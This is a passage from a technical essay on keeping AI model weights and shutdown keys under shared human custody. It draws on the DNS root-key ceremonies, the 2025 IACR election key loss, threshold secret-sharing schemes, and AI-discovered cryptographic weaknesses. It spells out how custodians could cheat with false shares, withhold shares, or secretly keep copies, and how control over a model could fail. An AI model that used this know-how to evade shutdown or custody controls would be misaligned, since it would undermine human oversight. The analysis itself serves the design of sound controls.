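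Staff generate a temporary root key in another HSM and publish its public half if both sites are out of reach, or if the HSMs have failed and the share holders cannot come. The custodians can therefore delay PTI but cannot veto its actions. This is sensible for the DNS because nearly everyone wants the signatures to continue. Cameras, tamper-evident bags and auditors make it hard to abuse these powers unnoticed, and IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. A developer who could drill open the regulator's box would be under much weaker control, particularly if the regulator's refusal was supposed to stop a model.

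### Checking that the shares still exist

A share that nobody has used for ten years may be lost or unreadable. The policy therefore requires every share holder to prove possession in a yearly inventory. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the holder provides evidence of the card and its tamper-evident bag, with a signed statement. The chip may have failed inside a sealed bag, so every five years the holder also brings the card to a ceremony, where staff test or update it. In April 2024 PTI replaced two of the seven holders and reissued the cards.

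The policy requires written recovery procedures both for the permanent loss of two to four shares and for the loss of more than four. These cases don't match the recovery threshold of five shares. After two losses the other five holders can still rebuild the backup key, but after three the remaining shares are not enough. Even then, PTI can issue new shares as long as an HSM still works. The danger is that the HSMs fail before anyone notices that three shares are missing, and the yearly inventory limits how long the losses can go unnoticed. In a 3-of-3 scheme with no other copy of the key, losing a single share makes the key unrecoverable.

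Ordinary ceremonies need up to 30 days' notice. In an emergency, IANA expects officers and share holders to reach a site within about 48 to 72 hours of the announcement, so they must keep their passports and any US visas valid. PTI can tolerate that delay because it normally has signatures in reserve.

### A pandemic, a discontinued device and a new key

The arrangement depends on people being able to travel, which they could not do in 2020. ICANN was preparing to replace the root key in 2021, but the replacement was delayed. A timeline from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, attributes the delay to the custodians' inability to travel and dates the return of face-to-face ceremonies to 2022. In between, officers attended only remotely. On 7 April 2020, PTI added a scenario to its disaster procedure that allows staff who expect a long disruption to produce extra signatures at one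 ceremony and store them until Verisign needs them. This keeps the DNS running, but it gives PTI signatures covering months when the officers have not met.

The pandemic may also have delayed the replacement of custodians, since a departing custodian hands over to a successor at a ceremony. After 2017, no new officer or share holder started until 2022, when five did.

PTI generated a new root key, KSK-2023, in April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July, but never used it to sign anything. The HSM model that held it had reached the end of its life, and ICANN explains that the move to new HSMs made another key necessary. PTI generated KSK-2024 on the new devices a year later. Until the change of keys, it had to maintain two kinds of HSM, one backed up on smartcards and the other on special backup HSMs. Keeping a key locked inside an HSM protects it from thieves but also ties the owner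 to the manufacturer. Losing a key to AI weights this way would be more serious, because a file encrypted under an abandoned key is unreadable.

Replacing a signing key is easier, but every machine that checks the signatures must learn the new public key. In the DNS, these machines are resolvers, the servers that look up names for users. ICANN postponed its first key change from 2017 to 2018 because it could not tell clearly how many resolvers were ready. For the second change, it published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025, 21 months before the key's first use. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new key after seeing it for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted KSK-2024.

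The change took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change had gone to plan. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German trade newsletter, describes a few isolated failures but no large outages. An administrator reported that mail had piled up on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its software included only the old key. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets a target of one change every three years, but this one came eight years after the last.

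AI chips controlled by signed orders would need similar preparation, because a chip that did not receive the new public key would reject valid orders. Depending on its design, it would then either stop working or become impossible to stop.

### From the root key to a model

A wrapping key is even smaller than the root key. A company could keep it in HSMs at two sites, split the key that encrypts its backups among outsiders, and inspect the shares every year. It could also use the same procedures for replacing custodians. But while a root-key ceremony produces signatures, which are public anyway and don't help anyone forge another, a wrapping-key ceremony produces the decrypted weights or a key that decrypts them. After one such ceremony, the operator no longer needs the custodians.

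The arrangement suits a shutdown key better, especially if a model needs regular permission to keep running. DNS signatures already work this way: they expire within weeks, and officers must meet to produce more. The designers would have to leave out the drill, though, and keep the stock of advance signatures small. Ordinary root signatures can expire up to 180 days after the ceremony, so under the same rule, a quorum that withdrew its consent to a model might have to wait half a year for it to stop. If the model instead runs until it receives a stop order, custodians may need two or three days to assemble before they can issue one.

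This arrangement suits the weights themselves poorly. The root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key, and a terabyte of weights is about four billion times as long. An HSM can finish signing with the root key in minutes and then go back into its safe, but a model in service needs its weights at all hours. PTI's officers must remain present while the HSM is active. Under that rule, a model serving users around the clock would need three custodians in the data centre day and night, and the operator could still read the weights.

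## The 2025 IACR election: a lost share, and the choice of k and n

The backup scheme for the internet's root key still works if two of its seven shares are lost. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences in cryptography, used a scheme that needed every share, and it failed in November 2025. IACR members had spent a month voting online to fill seven posts. Three custodians, called trustees, each held one share of the key needed to decrypt the result, and one of them lost his share.

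In its announcement of 21 November, IACR (2025) described the loss as an honest human mistake. It voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same candidates, to run until 20 December. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned from the role. IACR also promised a written procedure for trustees and a 2-of-3 threshold. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, took this threshold to apply to the new election.

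### Why one loss was enough

IACR used a web-based voting system called Helios. Each trustee picks a secret number s and publishes gˢ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Computing gˢ from s is easy, but recovering s from gˢ is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard to solve when the numbers are large enough and well chosen.

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the product of the three published values is g raised to the sum of the three secret numbers. This product is the election's public key, and the sum is the matching secret key, which nobody computes. Helios combines the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. Each trustee then applies their secret number to that total, and combining the three results decrypts it.

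The sum works like the safe deposit boxes that Karnin and colleagues described, where both a thief and the owner need every box. With k = n = 3, the smallest blocking set has n − k + 1 = 1 member. Outsiders cannot tell a lost share from a withheld one, so in a 3-of-3 scheme for an AI model, a custodian could block recovery by withholding a share and reporting it lost.

IACR wanted to ensure that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. It also had little choice of threshold, because Helios has no k-of-n option, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever about the failure. This simple design has the advantage that its key generation fits in a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee can review during the ceremony, as Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira note in *REACTIVE*,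 a 2024 paper on election trustees. A general k-of-n version needs much more code and several rounds of secret messages between the trustees.

The same paper describes a shortcut to 2-of-3 sharing. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their secret number to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three numbers, so any two trustees together have all three. The drawback is that each share is twice as long as the secret.

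### What the spare shares buy

Suppose each custodian independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share before anyone needs the secret. A 3-of-3 scheme requires all three shares, so recovery fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. A 2-of-3 scheme fails only if at least two custodians lose their shares, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73 per cent.

The calculation for theft is similar. If a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of obtaining each share, the chance that secrecy fails is the chance that the thief gets at least k of them.

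| Threshold | Losses that block recovery | Chance that recovery fails | Thefts that reveal the secret | Chance that secrecy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 3 | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.73% | 2 | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 0.38% | 5 | 0.0006% |

On these assumptions, IACR's move from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a failed recovery about 20 times less likely and a breach of secrecy 58 times more likely. The change slightly weakens security, according to *WTF*, a heise online news report. That is fair as a description of the absolute risk, which stays below 1 per cent, but any two trustees can now breach secrecy together, which IACR had designed the system to prevent. A commenter on Schneier's post recommended 3-of-5 instead, which would still stop two colluding trustees and would tolerate two lost shares. A breach would be about nine times more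 likely than with 3-of-3, because a thief could target any of ten groups of three trustees instead of one.

The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative. With a 1 per cent chance of losing each share, recovery fails about 3 per cent of the time for 3-of-3, 0.03 per cent for 2-of-3 and 0.001 per cent for 3-of-5. Spare shares therefore help most when the custodians are already reliable. A frontier model might attract an intelligence service with, say, a 30 per cent chance of compromising each custodian. Secrecy would then fail 16 per cent of the time for 3-of-5 and 2.9 per cent for 5-of-7.

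### Custodians who fail together

These figures assume that custodians fail independently, but real custodians often don't. Suppose three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme store their shares on the same model of device, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a defect wipes all three. The chance that recovery fails then rises from 0.12 per cent to 1.1 per cent, almost all of it due to the defect.

The effect on secrecy can be even greater. In a 5-of-7 scheme, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a supplier leaks the shares of three custodians. A thief would still need two more shares, but secrecy is about 24 times as likely to fail. If the same supplier serves five custodians, the risk is just over 1 per cent, more than 1,600 times the figure in the table. Adding an eighth or ninth custodian who buys from that supplier would not reduce this risk.

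Custodians who share an employer pose a similar problem, because the employer can give them orders and usually manages their computers. A shared jurisdiction is harder to avoid, and a government with power over three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme can force recovery or block it.

A designer can guard against a single failure of this kind by counting shares. No single supplier, employer or government should be able to reach k shares, or the n − k + 1 shares that block recovery. In a 3-of-5 scheme, this allows at most two shares per country, so the custodians must come from at least three countries. A 5-of-7 scheme also allows only two per country, because three missing shares block recovery, so it needs at least four countries. A 3-of-3 scheme can't meet the condition, because one missing share blocks recovery. The same limit applies separately to suppliers and employers, so five custodians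 in five countries would fail it if they all ran the developer's software.

### How trustees behave in practice

Benaloh and colleagues found much the same weakness in real elections. Trustees who represent the public rarely have the expertise to do more than press the buttons they are told to. Expert trustees understand the task better but usually have to use hardware and software from a single source. In both cases, an election authority that wanted to read votes could supply software that leaks the keys. It could also ask for extra decryptions, and the researchers doubt that anyone would notice.

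In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in the 2022 general election. They used devices with preinstalled software, and each device required its trustee's fingerprint. The election administrator kept the devices in safes and stored copies of the keys on thumb drives in the same place, in case a device failed. One office therefore had custody of all the devices and key copies, even though the cryptography required several trustees to act together.

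Swiss Post, which runs a voting system for Swiss government elections, keeps four keys on four machines with different operating systems, so that one software flaw is less likely to expose them all. Several teams manage the machines, but all the teams seem to work for Swiss Post. The cantons that organise the elections generate further keys, which may add some independence.

A university election at UCLouvain in Belgium came closer to the ideal. Trustees generated their keys on laptops without hard drives or network connections and kept control of them. They also made backup copies, since losing one key could have prevented the count. Outside experts supervised the procedure. Benaloh and colleagues point out that the public would probably blame the organiser for such a failure more than the volunteer who lost the key. Organisers therefore have an incentive to keep copies of every key, even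 if they don't want to read anyone's vote.

The evidence is a few published accounts, some with little detail, and the Idaho election had only 113 ballots. But IACR's trustees were professional cryptographers, and one of them lost a key. Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human trustees with secure hardware that signs a public record of every decryption. This would move much of the trust from people to chip manufacturers, and they acknowledge that the cheaper kinds of secure hardware have a long history of leaks.

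A regulator or auditor holding a secret share for an AI model would probably take the job more seriously than a volunteer in a small election, but it might still have to rely on the developer's software to show what it was approving.

### False shares

A custodian can also submit a false share. In *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* (1988), Martin Tompa and Heather Woll showed that a cheater can mislead the other custodians and still learn the secret. The earlier 3-of-5 example illustrates the attack. The secret is 5, and custodians 1, 2 and 4 have the shares 11, 4 and 2. Their multipliers modulo 17 are 14, 15 and 6.

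Custodian 1 knows the multipliers once the participants are known. Adding 11 to the first share changes the result by 14 × 11 = 154, which is 1 modulo 17. Custodian 1 therefore submits 11 + 11 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, and the group computes 14 × 5 + 15 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 142, which is 6 modulo 17. The other two custodians get the wrong secret, while custodian 1 subtracts 1 to get the right one.

If the secret is a wrapping key, the custodians will notice that the file doesn't decrypt, but they won't know who lied. By then the cheater has the key and needs only a copy of the encrypted file. Tompa and Woll's remedy is to give each custodian a random, secret evaluation point and to allow only a small fraction of the field's elements as secrets. A cheater then can't predict the effect of a false share, and the reconstructed secret will very probably fall outside the permitted range. The shares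 are longer than the secret, which is consistent with Karnin and colleagues' proof that no ideal scheme can detect tampering when exactly k custodians meet.

When more than k custodians meet, Reed–Solomon codes can correct false shares without any change to the scheme. Suppose the custodians submit m shares, of which e are false. The true polynomial fits the other m − e. Any other polynomial of degree below k agrees with the true one in at most k − 1 places, so it fits at most k − 1 correct shares and possibly all e false ones. The true polynomial therefore fits the most shares if m − e > k − 1 + e, that is, if m ≥ k + 2e.

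With all five shares of a 3-of-5 scheme, the custodians can correct one false share. If custodian 1 submits a share of 5 instead of 11, the four groups of three that exclude custodian 1 all compute the correct secret, which is also 5. The six groups that include custodian 1 each compute a different wrong secret. In larger schemes, decoding algorithms can find the correct secret without trying every group.

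A missing share uses up one spare share and a false one uses up two. If one of the five custodians is absent and another lies, the four shares fit no polynomial of degree below three. The custodians then know that someone has lied, but they cannot tell who or recover the secret.

### Checking the dealer

Error correction happens at reconstruction, perhaps years after a dishonest or careless dealer handed out bad shares. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check a share on arrival. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer publishes g raised to each coefficient of the polynomial. Custodian j can combine these values to compute g raised to the correct share, without learning the polynomial.

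A small example uses powers of 64 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as before. For f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x², the dealer publishes 64⁵ = 93, 64⁴ = 61 and 64² = 79. Custodian 3 computes 93 × 61³ × 79⁹, which is 64 modulo 103. The correct share, 1, passes the test because 64¹ = 64. If the dealer had sent 9, custodian 3 would get 64⁹ = 8 instead of 64 and could complain at once.

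Feldman's check is not perfectly secret, because one of the published values is g raised to the secret. In the example, anyone can list the 17 powers of 64 and see that 93 is the fifth power, so the secret is 5. With numbers of realistic size, the secret is safe only as long as the discrete logarithm problem stays hard.

Torben Pedersen's 1991 version keeps perfect secrecy. The dealer draws a second random polynomial and picks another public number, h, whose logarithm to the base g nobody should know. For each pair of coefficients a and b from the two polynomials, the dealer publishes gᵃhᵇ. Every possible a fits the published value with some b, so the value reveals nothing about a. Each custodian stores one value from each polynomial, which doubles the size of the share, and runs a check like Feldman's. But a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could hand out inconsistent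 shares that pass the check.

Pedersen's version is the safer choice for a key that protects model weights. An attacker can save Feldman's published values and wait years for a better algorithm for computing discrete logarithms. A dealer who wants to cheat in Pedersen's version has to solve the discrete logarithm problem before handing out the shares.

Better algorithms are a current concern. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to newer methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common setting for discrete logarithms, are probably broken or much weaker than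 cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident because the agency's earlier guidance had already favoured the same alternatives. If Valsorda is right, secrets shared with Feldman's method on those curves are at risk, but Shamir's scheme without published values is unaffected.

Custodians can also create a new key, such as one for signing shutdown orders, without a dealer. In one of Pedersen's protocols, each custodian picks a random number and shares it with the others by Feldman's method, and the key is the sum of these numbers. Benaloh and colleagues show how two dishonest custodians can take control of the key in a 3-of-3 version. One of them waits for the others to publish their values, then picks a key and publishes whatever value makes the product of all the values match it. This custodian can choose their other published values so that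 the honest custodian's check still succeeds. An earlier security proof did not account for this attack. A common remedy is to make each custodian prove that they know the number behind their published value.

### Shares stolen one at a time

A threshold of three offers less protection if a thief has ten years to collect the shares. If each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year, a given share has a 40 per cent chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance of losing at least three of five is 32 per cent. Losses accumulate at the same rate if nobody checks for them, which is a good argument for the root key's yearly share inventory.

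Shamir's advice to change the shares frequently addresses the theft problem. Yung, the trustee who lost his key in 2025, helped to develop the method in the 1990s under the name proactive secret sharing. A dealer changed the shares in the earlier 3-of-5 example, but the custodians can also do it themselves, without reconstructing the secret:

1. Each custodian draws a random polynomial of degree below k whose value at x = 0 is zero.
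2. Each custodian evaluates that polynomial at every custodian's point and sends the values privately to their owners. Feldman's published values let the recipients check that the polynomial really is zero at x = 0.
3. Each custodian adds all the values meant for their own point, including the one from their own polynomial, to their old share.
4. Everyone deletes the old shares and the values used to update them.

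As in that example, the secret stays the same, and old shares do not combine with new ones. If the custodians refresh the shares every year and shut out any thief before each refresh, the thief has to obtain three shares within the same year. The chance of that happening at least once in ten years is 1.2 per cent.

Every custodian must take part in a refresh or at least receive the updates. A custodian who misses the refresh holds a useless share until the others help replace it, so the method suits networked computers better than smartcards in sealed bags.

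Refreshing the shares also fails if custodians keep their old ones, which still reveal the secret. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief who stole one share in 2026 could find the second on an old backup tape and the third on a discarded laptop, however many refreshes had happened since. At least n − k + 1 custodians, or three in this scheme, must delete their old shares to leave fewer than k. Nobody can confirm remotely that a custodian has deleted every copy. Secure hardware can sign a statement that it erased its own copy, but the statement does not cover copies made earlier.

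## Weights in storage: sharing the file or sharing its key

The internet's root key and IACR's election key are at most a few hundred bytes long. A one-terabyte weights file is billions of times longer, so the size of each share starts to matter. Four designs cover the main options. All of them let any three of five custodians recover the file, but they differ in how much each custodian must store and what two custodians can learn together.

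### One polynomial, three designs

Three of the designs can use the polynomial from the earlier example, f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x² modulo 17, whose values at the points 1 to 5 are 11, 4, 1, 2 and 7. A real system would work with bytes in GF(256). The designs differ in how many of the three coefficients come from the file and how many are random.

In Shamir's scheme, only the 5 comes from the file, and the other two coefficients are random. This gives perfect secrecy, but for the terabyte file, each share is one terabyte and the scheme needs two terabytes of random numbers.

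Michael Rabin's information dispersal, published in 1989, takes all three coefficients from the file. The dealer cuts the file into groups of three bytes, uses each group as the coefficients of a polynomial, and gives each custodian one value per polynomial. Each share has one byte for every three in the file, or about 333 gigabytes for a one-terabyte file. Shares could not be any shorter, because three custodians need a terabyte between them to rebuild a file that does not compress. This is a Reed–Solomon code, and cloud storage services use such codes to recover data lost when disks break.

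Dispersal does not guarantee secrecy. Three unknown numbers modulo 17 have 4,913 possible combinations, but custodians 1 and 2 can narrow these to 17 using their shares, 11 and 4. If they guess any one of the three numbers correctly, they can calculate the other two. A thief with an earlier version of the model might guess many bytes correctly. Some software exposes more by giving three custodians readable thirds of the file and computing new values only for the other two.

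Ramp schemes lie in between. George Blakley and Catherine Meadows introduced them in 1984, and Hirosuke Yamamoto developed them soon afterwards. If the 5 and the 4 come from the file and the 2 is random, each polynomial carries two bytes of the file, so a share is 500 gigabytes and the dealer needs 500 gigabytes of random numbers. One custodian learns nothing, because the random coefficient masks the share. Two custodians can cancel that coefficient by multiplying the first share by four and subtracting the second, which leaves 3a + 2b, where a and b are the two numbers from the file. In this example, the result is 4 × 11 − 4 = 40, or 6 modulo 17. Of the 289 possible pairs, 17 fit, so the two custodians have half of the information in the pair.

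In this example, the custodians still do not know either number for certain. But if their points had been 1 and 16, their shares would have differed by 2b, and they could have calculated b. Yamamoto called a ramp scheme strong if it prevents such leaks.

In a general ramp scheme with parameter L, any k custodians can recover the file and any k − L learn nothing about it. Each custodian beyond k − L adds 1/L of the information, and each share is 1/L as long as the file. Setting L = 1 gives Shamir's scheme, and L = k gives dispersal. Larger groups allow a better compromise between share size and secrecy. For example, a 5-of-7 scheme with L = 3 has shares of 333 gigabytes, and any two custodians still learn nothing.

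### Encrypting first

In 1993 Hugo Krawczyk found a way to get shares as small as Rabin's without giving up secrecy against realistic attackers. The dealer follows five steps:

1. Draw a random 256-bit key.
2. Encrypt the weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard.
3. Split the encrypted file into five fragments by Rabin's method.
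4. Split the key into five shares by Shamir's method.
5. Give each custodian one fragment and one key share, then erase the key and the unencrypted file.

To recover the weights, three custodians rebuild the encrypted file from their fragments and the key from their shares. Each custodian stores 333 gigabytes plus 32 bytes. The dealer needs only 96 random bytes, 32 for the key and 64 for the coefficients that hide it.

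Two custodians learn nothing about the key from their key shares, so they can learn no more about the weights than a thief who has part of the encrypted file and no key. If the cipher is sound, they cannot feasibly compute which of two files of equal length the dealer encrypted. This security is computational because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key.

| Design | Each custodian stores | All five store | Random numbers needed | One custodian learns | Two custodians learn |
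|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir, every byte | 1 TB | 5 TB | 2 TB | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ramp scheme, L = 2 | 500 GB | 2.5 TB | 500 GB | Nothing | Up to half of the file's information |
| Rabin's dispersal | 333 GB | 1.67 TB | None | Up to a third | Up to two thirds |
| Krawczyk's method | 333 GB + 32 bytes | 1.67 TB | 96 bytes | Nothing, if the cipher holds | Nothing, if the cipher holds |

Krawczyk's method is also much easier to maintain. When five custodians refresh their shares, each sends the other four an update as long as a share. These updates total 20 terabytes per refresh with Shamir sharing of the whole file, but only 640 bytes with Krawczyk's method, because the custodians refresh only the key shares. A thief could collect three fragments over several years, but would still have to steal three key shares between two consecutive refreshes.

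False shares are also easier to handle, because the dealer can publish a hash of each fragment and key share. A quorum can then reject a false share at once instead of searching for the polynomial that fits the most shares, so a false share does no more harm than a missing one. Publishing hashes rules out perfect secrecy, which this design does not offer anyway.

Splitting only the key and keeping complete encrypted copies in data centres is simpler, but a thief who has copied the encrypted file needs just three 32-byte key shares. In Krawczyk's full method, the thief also has to move a terabyte of fragments out of three organisations, which someone may notice.

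### Two terabytes of randomness

Shamir's scheme keeps perfect secrecy only if its coefficients are truly random, but most software generates them from a short seed. Linux, for example, generates random numbers with the ChaCha20 cipher and a 256-bit seed, which it replaces from time to time.

Suppose the dealer's software in the toy example draws one random number, 4, and sets the other coefficient to half of it, 2. Custodians 1 and 2 know the rule but not the number. Their shares give them two equations, s + 10t = 11 and s + 4t = 4 modulo 17, where t is the random number and s is the secret. The only solution is t = 4 and s = 5. If the coefficients had been independent, the custodians would have had two equations in three unknowns, and every secret would have remained possible.

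Suppose that all the coefficients for the real file come from a single 256-bit seed. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, subtracting the resulting coefficients from one custodian's share to get a candidate file each time. Weights compress poorly, but even a file that shrinks by 1 per cent has 80 billion bits of regularity, so only the right seed would produce something that looks like weights. The attacker would then have the whole model. In Krawczyk's method, an attacker who finds the key but holds only one fragment gets at most a third of the information. Sharing the file itself takes the most storage, yet a careless version that generates its coefficients from one seed is weaker than Krawczyk's method if the cipher fails.

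Real random numbers are slow to produce in such quantities. A hardware source that delivered 30 megabytes a second would need about 18.5 hours to produce two terabytes. The dealer also has to trust the source, because no statistical test can distinguish physical noise from the output of a good cipher whose seed the manufacturer knows. Adding the outputs of several independent devices helps, since the sum is random if any one of them is. Afterwards the dealer must erase all two terabytes, because anyone who has them can recover the file from one share.

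### What AI has broken so far

Perfect secrecy does not depend on any cipher, which seems more valuable now that AI systems are finding new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview.

One is on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard and is not yet in use. HAWK is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that two years of expert review had missed, and used it to search for the key faster. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Attacking the smallest version now takes 2³⁸ operations, where it had seemed to need 2⁶⁴. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the figure for a larger version, HAWK-512, fell from a target of 2¹²⁸ to at most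 2¹⁰⁸, so that version remains out of reach in practice. HAWK signs messages and does not encrypt files, so none of the four storage designs would use it.

The other attack is on AES, which Krawczyk's method might well use. AES scrambles its input in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds. The model made the best attack on seven-round AES-128 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choice. A terabyte file contains only about 2³⁶ blocks, and a thief who has the encrypted file cannot choose any of them.

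Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms behind their December disclosure. Anthropic wrote in the joint statement that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are American schemes designed to resist quantum computers. It added that both companies would move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected what else was public on 4 December. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word, and Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Soghoian warned against confusing these private findings with the lattice papers Anthropic published on 30 November. One of those papers describes a quantum attack on two of the post-quantum standards, but *AI 'encryption-breaking'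 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that it posed no immediate threat.

All the deployed algorithms named in these reports are public-key schemes, and nobody has publicly reported a break of full AES or any other standard symmetric cipher. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that symmetric ciphers are secure than it may seem, because the National Security Agency's list of suspect algorithms, which Valsorda quotes, covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates.

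Better evidence comes from how these ciphers work. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quotes Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". Public-key schemes need a clean mathematical structure, which may contain a shortcut that a new theorem could expose, while the designers of symmetric ciphers try to leave no structure. Aumasson adds that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers look for statistical patterns in how changing the input affects the output, and that researchers have already searched for these patterns thoroughly. He expects AI not to break any established scheme.

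His argument is strongest for AES, the most heavily studied cipher, and less reassuring for others. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs. Anthropic's model found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs and takes a desktop computer a few hours at most. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. According to Anthropic, models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers.

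Someone who steals an encrypted file today can also keep it until a better attack appears. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Model weights probably don't need to stay secret that long, because newer models overtake them within a few years. The relevant risk for weights is that AES will be broken soon, which looks unlikely.

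The drawbacks of using Shamir's scheme on the file itself are the random numbers it needs, the 20 terabytes of updates, and the need for each custodian to guard a large disk for years. The five terabytes of disk space is a trivial expense for a company that spends $100 million on training. An easier precaution is to encrypt the file twice, with two unrelated ciphers and independent keys, so that an attacker has to break both. This increases each key share from 32 bytes to 64.

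Perfect secrecy for the whole file makes most sense for a model that its developer has withdrawn as too dangerous and may never run again. It adds much less protection for a model in service, since the weights are readable while the model runs.

The weaknesses reported in December are a more immediate problem for delivering the shares. If the dealer sends them over the internet, their secrecy usually depends on a public-key exchange, often one that uses the curves Valsorda suspects. He warns that recordings of such connections could become readable much sooner than expected. An eavesdropper who had recorded three deliveries would then have a quorum, even if the dealer had used Shamir's scheme with perfect random numbers. Delivering the shares by courier or in person avoids the problem. Sending them over a connection that uses the new post-quantum standards greatly reduces the risk but makes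 their secrecy depend on computational assumptions again.

### Copies the developer keeps

None of the four designs restrains a developer who keeps another copy of the weights, because the developer can split the final file correctly and still run the model from the other copy. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, throughout training so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. A checkpoint from a few days before the end probably performs almost as well as the finished model. There may also be copies for testing and compressed versions that are cheaper to serve.

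Cryptography cannot prove that the developer has kept no other copy of the weights, because a copy on an unplugged disk does not change the shares or anything else the custodians can observe. The custodians also cannot tell from their shares whether the file is the right one. They could reconstruct it on an isolated machine and compare the model's outputs with those of the public service, but the weights would then be readable on that machine.

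Controls on training can make it somewhat harder to take a secret copy of the weights. If the custodians create the key before training begins, the cluster can encrypt every checkpoint as it saves it. Limits on outgoing data and inspections of the storage logs would also help. But the machines that train the model must have readable weights in memory, and the developer normally runs those machines.

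How much a spare copy of the weights matters depends on the purpose of the scheme. A developer worried about theft has every reason to delete its spare copies. If the custodians are meant to keep the model available if the developer goes bankrupt, a spare copy does no harm. But a regulator that wants to stop the developer from running the model alone gains almost nothing from holding a share, unless it has another way to find the copies.

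### Deleting a model by destroying shares

The threshold also lets custodians delete a model together. If a blocking set, such as any three custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme, destroys its shares, no one can recover a file shared with Shamir's scheme, even with unlimited computing power.

With Krawczyk's method, three custodians can delete the weights in seconds by destroying 96 bytes of key shares. The encrypted fragments survive, however, so the weights stay unrecoverable only as long as the cipher is secure. If the three custodians also destroy their fragments, at most two thirds of the encrypted file remains, which limits the damage if someone breaks the cipher later. Under Rabin's dispersal, the other two custodians would still have up to two thirds of the information in the weights, and under the ramp scheme up to half.

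A custodian can pretend to destroy a share. If one of the three custodians deleting their shares does this, the kept share and the two survivors still make a quorum. To tolerate c custodians who secretly keep their shares, n − k + 1 + c custodians must take part in the deletion. If all five take part, the deletion works even if two of them cheat.

The choice of k also affects whether the custodians who delete the model could copy it first. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the three custodians needed for deletion are also a quorum, so they could reconstruct the weights and then destroy their shares in front of witnesses. In a 5-of-7 scheme, three custodians can delete the model but cannot reconstruct it without two others.

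Deletion, like custody, works only if no other copy exists. It fails if someone forgot a checkpoint or an operator kept a copy of the weights from an earlier release. A government that orders a developer to delete a dangerous model could watch all five custodians destroy their shares and still not know whether the model was gone.

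## Releasing the key to a GPU cluster that proves what it runs

The custodians of an encrypted model must eventually let a machine decrypt it. If they give the file key to the data centre's operator, the operator can copy both the key and the weights. A more restrictive design releases the key only to a machine that can prove what hardware it has and what software it is running.

The design uses trusted execution environments (TEEs). Recent Intel and AMD server processors can isolate a whole virtual machine from the operator, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can extend that protection to the calculations they do for it. The chips also sign an attestation, a statement of what they are running. This is called confidential computing. Anthropic, quoting an industry consortium, defines it as protecting data in use inside an attested, hardware-based TEE. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture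 for developers to run frontier models on their customers' machines without giving the customers the weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

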